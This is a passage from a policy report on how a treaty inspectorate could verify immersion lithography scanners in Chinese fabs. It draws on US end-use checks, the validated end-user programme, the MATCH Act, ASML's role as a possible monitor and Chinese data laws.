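The last step required China's consent, which BIS did not have at first. The programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, and BIS had reportedly stopped taking new applications by then. The programme survived after China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, agreed in early 2009 to allow site visits. The parties to a scanner treaty should agree on site access before anyone receives the benefits of approval.

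Vetting a company once was not enough. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American nonprofit, alleged that two of the first five approved companies had ties to the Chinese military. SMIC was also among the five, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020.

### From site approvals to annual licences

The validated end-user programme became much more important to chipmakers after the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022. The US government initially waived the restrictions for foreign-owned fabs in China. In 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a lasting exemption by widening their approvals under the programme to cover most American equipment, software and technology. TSMC's Nanjing fab received its approval in 2024.

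A new administration reversed this in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) revoked the authorizations of three companies, effective 31 December: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). The Dalian fab was still listed under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had agreed to buy it in 2020 and had since taken control. Fortune (2025) reported that US officials had separately told TSMC they were ending the approval for its Nanjing fab.

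The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) objected that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS said it would license what the fabs needed to keep operating, but did not intend to license expansion or technology upgrades. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, equal to about 3% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025. Those took an average of 62 days each.

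Annual licences have since replaced the approvals. TSMC said its licence lets suppliers ship controlled goods to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (quoted in Cao, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, 2025). Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). These licences limit quantities (AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026).

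Maintaining a fab is hard to distinguish from improving it. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027 and upgrading existing production lines, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). US officials have held back new capacity more easily. SK Hynix asked for licences to fill empty cleanroom space in Dalian, and its American subsidiary, Solidigm, made a $45 billion project in New York conditional on getting them. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, AsiaOne reports. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, opposed the expansion but did not formally refuse it.

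On 4 December the licences were still outstanding and Solidigm had dropped its plan for a New York chip factory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A weaker market for flash memory also contributed to the decision.

An annual licence with quantity limits is a better model for a scanner inspectorate than the old approvals, because officials can compare deliveries with an agreed total. But the Dalian negotiations show that an equipment decision can become part of a bargain over investment, and inspectors' access to a fab should not depend on such bargains.

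The American licences also provide less information about scanners than about other tools. American companies make much of the equipment that etches, coats and measures wafers, but most of China's scanners came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### Ordinary end-use checks

Most Chinese buyers of controlled American goods never had validated end-user status. For them, BIS relies on two kinds of end-use check. It uses a pre-licence check to confirm that the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised.

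The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how a post-shipment verification works. Specialists choose risky shipments from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An export control officer, usually based at an embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer. The specialist recommends one of three ratings:

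- **Favourable**, if the buyer is complying fully.
- **Unfavourable**, if there are signs of diversion or another violation.
- **Unverified**, if the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared.

An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start a preliminary investigation.

In China these visits go through MOFCOM. In April 2004 a Chinese vice-minister and an American under secretary exchanged letters agreeing on procedures for the visits. For some purchases, the American exporter must also request an end-user statement from MOFCOM, through the buyer, before applying for a licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

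This let MOFCOM prevent a check simply by not arranging one. Former BIS officials say it often obstructed visits, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). In October 2022, BIS responded with a policy of penalizing the buyer for government obstruction. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List.

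MOFCOM soon became "more forthcoming", according to Alan Estevez, who then led BIS. Estevez added that such changes of attitude had happened before and might not last. The inspector general's figures for post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong fit this account:

| US fiscal year | Verifications approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

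The number of verifications almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022, the month of the new policy. The threat of listing probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway. Some companies still avoided inspection. Export Compliance Daily reports that when BIS added 32 entities to the Entity List in September 2025, 23 of them in China, its reasons included evading end-use checks.

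### How many checks and how many officers

The table shows 642 verifications over five years. In the same period there were 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or 14,600 for every verification. This ratio exaggerates the gap because most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. It would be fairer to count only exports of controlled goods, but the audit does not give the number of controlled exports.

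Follow-up was poor even for the shipments that BIS selected. The inspector general found that 99 of the 642 verifications had stayed open for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. For the other 76, specialists had not completed the paperwork on time, so 13 buyers with unsatisfactory results were missing from the watch list. BIS's case system could not flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to look through the records one by one. Management learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

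The number of checks that concerned chipmaking tools is not public because the published audit redacts the types of goods. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, so none of those checks involved a new immersion scanner, which costs about €65 million.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few export control officers overseas to do end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, about 88% of them done by these officers. BIS had 12 of them overseas in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), so each averaged about 135 checks a year. A column by the Japanese company Timewell places two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. Officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have none, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

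Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65, and that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". More visits will help only if someone can follow up on the results. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the average enforcement agent's workload at 26 cases and 19 leads.

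A scanner inspectorate could plausibly inspect China's immersion scanners with a similar number of visits. Checking about 340 scanners every three months would mean 1,360 checks a year, nearly eight times the number of verifications approved in 2024. But if the scanners were in 30 fabs, a figure assumed here for illustration, inspectors would need 120 visits a year. Each visit would take longer than a typical end-use check, because inspectors would have to count every scanner and read its seals.

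BIS can also catch violations without entering a fab. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with the American toolmaker Applied Materials over illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. A case like this depends on what the seller shipped and where, which investigators can often establish from the seller's records.

There are no comparable public figures for Dutch or Japanese visits to Chinese fabs. Both governments can require a signed end-use statement before they license an export, but the statement is only a promise unless someone checks it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) found that the two countries had largely matched American restrictions on China as a whole but not those aimed at particular fabs. Dutch officials might therefore have had no reason to object to an export to a fab that American officials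 would have refused.

### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by a bridge. An overhead track carries wafers across it automatically, so the two cleanrooms can work as a single fab, but US rules treat the buildings as separate. One is on the Entity List and is used for advanced chips, including AI chips. The operator of the other says it makes only older kinds of chip, and at the time of that report it could import most of the tools its neighbour could not.

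Suppose the unrestricted building buys an immersion scanner and an officer comes to check it. The officer confirms the serial number, finds the scanner in its declared bay processing wafers for car parts, and rates the check favourable. That night the track brings AI wafers from the restricted building, the scanner prints a layer on them, and the track takes them back. The scanner stays in its declared bay throughout, and the officer's record remains accurate.

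Seals and exit cameras would not help either, since only the wafers move, so inspectors would need to watch the bridge. In the middle case used earlier, one scanner supports about 3,000 wafers a month with 40 immersion exposures each. Wafers usually travel in pods of 25. If each wafer crossed the bridge and returned for every exposure, the track would carry 320 pods a day. If the unrestricted building also did the etching and other steps between exposures, each wafer might need only one return trip, and the track would carry only eight pods a day. That could easily be mistaken for routine sharing between two fabs with the same owner.

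Patel and colleagues show that a bridge connects the buildings, and they ask whether anyone believes that SMIC shares nothing between them. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they do not document any diversion over the bridge, and SMIC could have used it only for permitted work. Their evidence shows that the rules made diversion possible and that a visit to one building could not rule it out.

Patel and colleagues found similar arrangements elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, an unrestricted company, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. Both belong to what they call Huawei's fab network. They also note that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. To prevent this, the Select Committee on the CCP wants toolmakers to be allowed to sell only to the final user, with notice to BIS of each export and technology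 to track the equipment's location.

Location tracking would detect a scanner leaving a warehouse for the wrong fab, but it would miss the bridge for the same reason the officer did. Patel and colleagues recommend repeating end-use checks regularly, because a fab can easily change what a tool does after the first visit. They also argue that governments should assume they have no control over how a tool is used once it is in China.

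Treaty inspectors would not have to accept that conclusion, because they could enter both buildings. The treaty should treat fabs as one site if wafers can pass between them, whatever the companies' names, and require owners to declare every bridge, tunnel and regular wafer shipment. The track's control system has to monitor each pod's location, so the fab should already have records of the traffic. Inspectors could compare these records with the scanner's exposure counts and mask identifiers, then pick some of the wafers that crossed and ask to see the finished chips.

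### What a treaty inspectorate could reuse

The procedures for obtaining consent are the part of the existing checks that would be most useful in a treaty. MOFCOM has two decades of experience receiving foreign officials at commercial sites, and a treaty could keep it as the point of contact. Visits by appointment would work for the yearly check of module numbers, but a surprise count of scanners would require a separate right to short-notice access.

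A safeguards system could also borrow the validated end-user programme's model of site approval, which ties named goods to a named address and includes on-site review as a condition. The programme's annual report format is less suitable because it covers quantities and values but not the serial numbers that the registry relies on.

The "unverified" rating is worth copying because it lets inspectors record a failed visit without accusing anyone of diversion. But the 2022 deadlines are too long for scanners. The two 60-day periods total about four months, and a crew could move an immersion scanner and restart it in two to four months. The ten-day deadline suggested earlier for producing a missing scanner would be much safer.

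A larger weakness is that an end-use check usually begins with a shipment. American officials have no new reason to visit a scanner that reached China in 2015, and they may never have a reason to visit a Chinese-built one. Officials also see least of the fabs that worry Washington most, because a fab that receives no licensed goods has no licensed shipments to verify. BIS granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under the previous administration, but only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Treaty inspections would have to start from the registry, with every covered scanner subject to a visit regardless of when it arrived or who made it.

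American officers also work for China's main rival. Their findings can get a fab blacklisted, so a Chinese company has reason to show them as little as possible even if it is obeying the rules. Chinese officials have no equivalent programme for inspecting scanners in American fabs. Beijing would more easily accept an international inspectorate that had the same rights in American fabs as in Chinese ones.

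A treaty inspectorate would also lack the threat that made the American checks work. BIS can punish a refused visit by cutting off American goods, although that matters less to a fab that is already cut off or can buy Chinese tools. An inspectorate has no goods to withhold, so the treaty's members would have to agree in advance on how to respond to a state that keeps inspectors out.

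## Whether toolmakers can be neutral monitors

An agreement could try to make the toolmakers, ASML, Nikon and Canon, its monitors. They hold the delivery records, and their staff already work inside fabs. Unlike an inspectorate, they could also withhold parts and engineers from a state that refuses visits.

Toolmakers would provide useful evidence but would be poor judges of whether a state has complied, because they earn money from the fabs they would be watching and answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments, both US allies. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would cut off most servicing of scanners at Chinese-owned fabs, is the main current test of whether a vendor could keep monitoring during a dispute.

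### What the vendors could offer

ASML could start immediately, whereas a new inspectorate would need years to train people who can tell a genuine wafer stage from a substitute.

ASML also has a commercial reason to keep its customers' secrets. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete with one another, yet all three let ASML's engineers into their fabs. If ASML passed one company's secrets to another, its customers would probably restrict that access. But a Chinese fab that trusts ASML not to share its recipes with Samsung could still expect ASML to obey an order from the Dutch government.

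Nikon and Canon would add less to monitoring than ASML, because they made few or none of the immersion scanners in use. None of the three could monitor Chinese-made scanners, since Beijing is very unlikely to let foreign competitors inspect them.

### Income from the monitored fabs

ASML could lose far more than one customer by reporting a missing scanner, because governments might respond by ending servicing across China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be €4.6–4.9 billion a year, based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of service revenue at risk as only $1–1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost machine sales.

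A treaty could fine vendors for concealing a violation, but the fine would have to be large. On purely financial grounds, ASML would report a missing scanner only if:

chance of exposure × fine > chance that a report leads to a ban × cost of the ban

As an illustration, suppose ASML saw a 50% chance that someone would expose its silence and a 10% chance that a report would lead to a ban costing it €4.6 billion. The fine would have to exceed 0.1 × 4.6 / 0.5, or €0.92 billion, for silence to cost more than reporting. The Dutch government would probably have to collect the fine, so enforcement would depend on a government that China has reason to distrust.

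The opposite bias, towards accusing fabs too readily, could grow as Chinese fabs buy scanners from ASML's Chinese competitors. The automatic visit records proposed earlier would largely avoid both biases.

### Orders from home governments

Toolmakers' existing legal duties are to their home governments. EU law requires exporters to notify their national authority if they know an unlisted item is meant for certain military uses. Nikon and Canon need export licences from Japan's trade ministry, which added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. No treaty requires these companies to tell an international body where their machines are.

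The Dutch government has overruled ASML's plans more than once. According to IO+, it blocked the company's first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two advanced immersion models to China.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is a useful comparison. It describes itself as neutral and serves banks in rival states. But it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022 because EU law required it to. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave data to the US Treasury under subpoenas that stayed secret until 2006. A scanner vendor could likewise be ordered to stop serving a customer or to share what it knows.

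### The reported shut-off for EUV machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to its unnamed sources, American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. When the Dutch government met ASML to discuss the threat, the company assured officials that it could disable the machines remotely.

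ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on Bloomberg's account, and the mechanism has not been publicly described. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable, but he attributed this to their dependence on constant contact with foreign suppliers, not to a remote switch. Bloomberg's account concerned EUV machines in Taiwan, so it is not evidence that ASML can disable immersion scanners in China.

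The account is plausible, because ASML's remote-access system can carry commands. However, the fab normally has to approve them and could unplug the connection, so a shut-off that worked against an occupying army would need a way around both obstacles. A scanner could be designed to stop when it no longer receives a periodic authorisation, but no public evidence shows that ASML's machines work this way.

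A state asked to accept a vendor link would still have to take the possibility seriously, because it could not easily be ruled out. Running a scanner offline for six months could exclude a short timer but not a dormant command. The state could reduce the risk with a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. Logs could leave the fab through the diode, but no command could come in. Remote repairs would need a second connection, which the fab could switch on for each job. The state might also want to examine software updates before installing them, since a diode does not remove code already in the machine.

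If a treaty used a shut-off to punish violations, every state would have a reason to disconnect its scanners in a crisis, when inspectors would most need the data.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, defines servicing broadly to cover work in person or online, including installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates and training. Anyone doing such work at a covered facility would need a licence, and officials would have a policy of denying it.

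Covered facilities include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and every site belonging to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker. At these sites, the rules could apply to machines with any American content, which probably includes dry scanners. The controls would also cover immersion scanners elsewhere in China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. ASML could therefore keep visiting Samsung's fab in Xi'an after losing access to SMIC's fabs.

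The text as introduced has no exception for verification. An engineer who only read a serial number might not be "servicing" the scanner, but one who tested or diagnosed it for an inspectorate would need a licence.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls:

| Days after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 | US officials list the covered equipment and facilities |
| 90 | They brief Congress on talks with allies |
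| 150 | They certify whether each ally has adopted equivalent controls or diplomacy has failed |
| Up to 240 | Latest certification date if officials use the single 90-day waiver |

If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the ally's equipment. It would do so by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American software, technology or components, according to the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The Senate text sets no separate deadline for these regulations. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would end in late May 2027.

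### Support, opposition and the defence bill

The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced its version on 22 April, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by 22 July, according to TrendForce (2026). Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it on 3 December.

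Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until the next year if Congress could not amend it in time.

The servicing rules may also have changed. Faisal writes that negotiators softened them, requiring ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools instead of banning the work outright. But the Senate text already relied on licences, so the change would matter only if negotiators also dropped the policy of denying those licences.

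Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close the gap between American and allied controls, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, considers DUV lithography the easiest point in China's AI supply chain to control. Representative Bill Huizenga argues that China uses American and allied equipment to modernise its military (Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

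The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government prefers to decide on licences case by case. Prime Minister Rob Jetten later called the bill "extremely unwise", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against it in Washington in the second week of December.

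ASML's objection, which Dassen made in October, is that limiting sales would only push its Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Moolenaar's argument also assumes that China intends to replace foreign machines. ASML and Moolenaar disagree about whether continued access to the company's equipment would slow or help that effort.

China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan in July, and its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+ expects Beijing to retaliate if the bill passes, perhaps by limiting exports of critical raw materials.

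### Ending service removes the observer

A servicing ban conflicts with a monitoring system that relies on the vendor, because the vendor would lose its view of the fleet on the day its engineers left. Without the vendor, scanners wear out gradually, and an immersion fleet with spare parts could keep printing for years.

Each ASML machine in China gets about 17 service visits a year, as roughly estimated earlier. At that rate, inspectors would lose about 5,100 dated sightings a year if a service ban covered 300 immersion scanners. Yet most of those scanners would still be running after a year, assuming the middle failure rate in the run-down model.

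The surviving machines would also become harder to identify. According to IO+, critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have. Owners would have more reason to strip one scanner to repair another, and ASML's records would no longer show which modules were in which machine.

A ban can still make sense for a government that expects no treaty and mainly wants to reduce China's output of AI chips. The choice is harder if the government might want an agreement later. It could keep ASML as an observer by licensing basic maintenance on condition that the company records the serial numbers of each scanner and its main modules. If it decided on a full ban, it could at least allow ASML one last visit to each machine to record these numbers. That would give future inspectors a starting inventory, though it would be out of date as soon as someone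 moved a scanner.

### Chinese law on vendor reports

China could use its data laws to block vendor reporting. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. ASML's Chinese subsidiary might break this rule if it sent service records to US export-control officials. An international inspectorate probably wouldn't count as a foreign law-enforcement agency, but ASML would want Beijing to confirm that.

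Companies may also need a security review before they send "important data" abroad. Rules from March 2024 let a company assume that its data is not "important" unless the authorities have notified it or published a classification. The authorities could therefore later restrict a scanner's location that was previously legal to send. The treaty should list the permitted data fields, such as serial number, fab and visit date, and require each state to exempt them from its data laws.

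China's anti-sanctions laws mainly concern companies that stop doing business. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies, which can sue for damages. Separate rules from the same year let the commerce ministry order companies in China not to comply with certain foreign laws. In April 2026 the State Council added regulations that allow countermeasures against unlawful foreign jurisdiction, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

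ASML could therefore face penalties in China if it broke a service contract to comply with the MATCH Act, and in the United States if it honoured the contract. Reporting is a less direct risk, but if a service record led Washington to blacklist a Chinese fab, the fab might sue ASML for helping to enforce sanctions. To reduce that risk, the treaty should forbid governments from using inspection data for their own export controls.

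A dispute over company audits suggests that Beijing can change such rules when it wants the benefits of a deal. For years, Chinese secrecy law kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and by December their agency reported complete access. Fabs are far more sensitive than audit papers, so scanner inspectors should not expect to get access as quickly.

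### Four ways to divide the work

Governments could divide the work between vendors and inspectors in four ways. The table shows how well each would work if a state distrusts the vendor, a government orders the vendor to stop, or a state leaves the treaty.

| Arrangement | State distrusts the vendor | Government orders the vendor to stop | State leaves the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor acts as monitor | Fails, since the vendor's word is the evidence | Monitoring ends | Engineers may stay for business, but have no duty to report |
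| Vendor supplies records to an international inspectorate | Works if inspectors check the machines | New records end, but old ones remain useful | Old inventory survives and slowly goes out of date |
| Paired inspectors from rival states | Works best | Visits continue with less technical help | Access ends, but both sides keep copies of past findings |
| Guaranteed service in exchange for inspection | Works only if the state believes the guarantee | Fails unless someone else can supply parts and engineers | Service ends, which makes leaving costly |

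Making the vendor the monitor is the weakest choice. It would be cheap and quick, but a single government order could end it, as happened at Jinhua. China would also have no independent way to challenge a false accusation.

If ASML instead gave its records to an inspectorate, China would not have to take them on trust, because inspectors could check them at the fab. The Dutch government could still order ASML to falsify new entries, but changes to old entries would be detectable if ASML had already published hashes of them. The inspected state also has no control over records of past deliveries.

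Having each side inspect the other would deal with distrust better than relying on toolmakers. Argentina and Brazil, which both once ran nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards, created a joint inspection agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and the IAEA draws its own conclusions. But the two governments had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, so the same approach may not work for the United States and China.

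A Chinese and an American inspector could visit each fab together, read the scanners' serial numbers and sign a joint report. If they disagree, each should be able to file a separate account, and an inspector from a neutral country should repeat the check. Chipmakers would worry about spying, particularly if a Chinese inspector entered a fab with EUV machines. Covering sensitive equipment and keeping inspectors to a fixed route would reduce that risk, since they need to see only the scanners and their serial numbers. Toolmakers could train the inspectors without joining the visits.

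Guaranteed service would give a state a reason to accept all this. If a fab passed its inspections, it could buy maintenance and parts for its registered scanners. If it refused an inspection, service would stop after a fixed period. The inspectorate should decide when to stop service, because a state would not trust the vendor or its home government to be fair.

The guarantee would be hard to make credible. The US and Dutch governments would have to exempt treaty service from their export controls, and the MATCH Act as introduced would prevent that for most Chinese-owned fabs. Supporters of the Act would also object that guaranteed maintenance keeps China's AI chip production running. The exchange therefore makes sense only if the treaty also limits what the fabs may make.

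Nuclear fuel provides a partial model for a guarantee that one government can't easily cancel. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply for political reasons and have complied with safeguards. A scanner treaty could create a similar reserve of spare parts in a neutral country. For China's immersion fleet, the reserve would have to supply the roughly 170 modules a year estimated earlier, plus about 400 laser chambers if each lasted ten months. It would also need engineers who could install the parts without ASML's help.

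Linking service to inspection is risky because ending one can end the other. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and accepted IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. In November 2002 a US-led consortium suspended the oil shipments after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The next month North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors.

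To make a sudden withdrawal less attractive, vendors should supply a new module only when the fab returns the old one. A state could then keep its scanners running while in the treaty but could not use the guarantee to stockpile years of spare parts before leaving.
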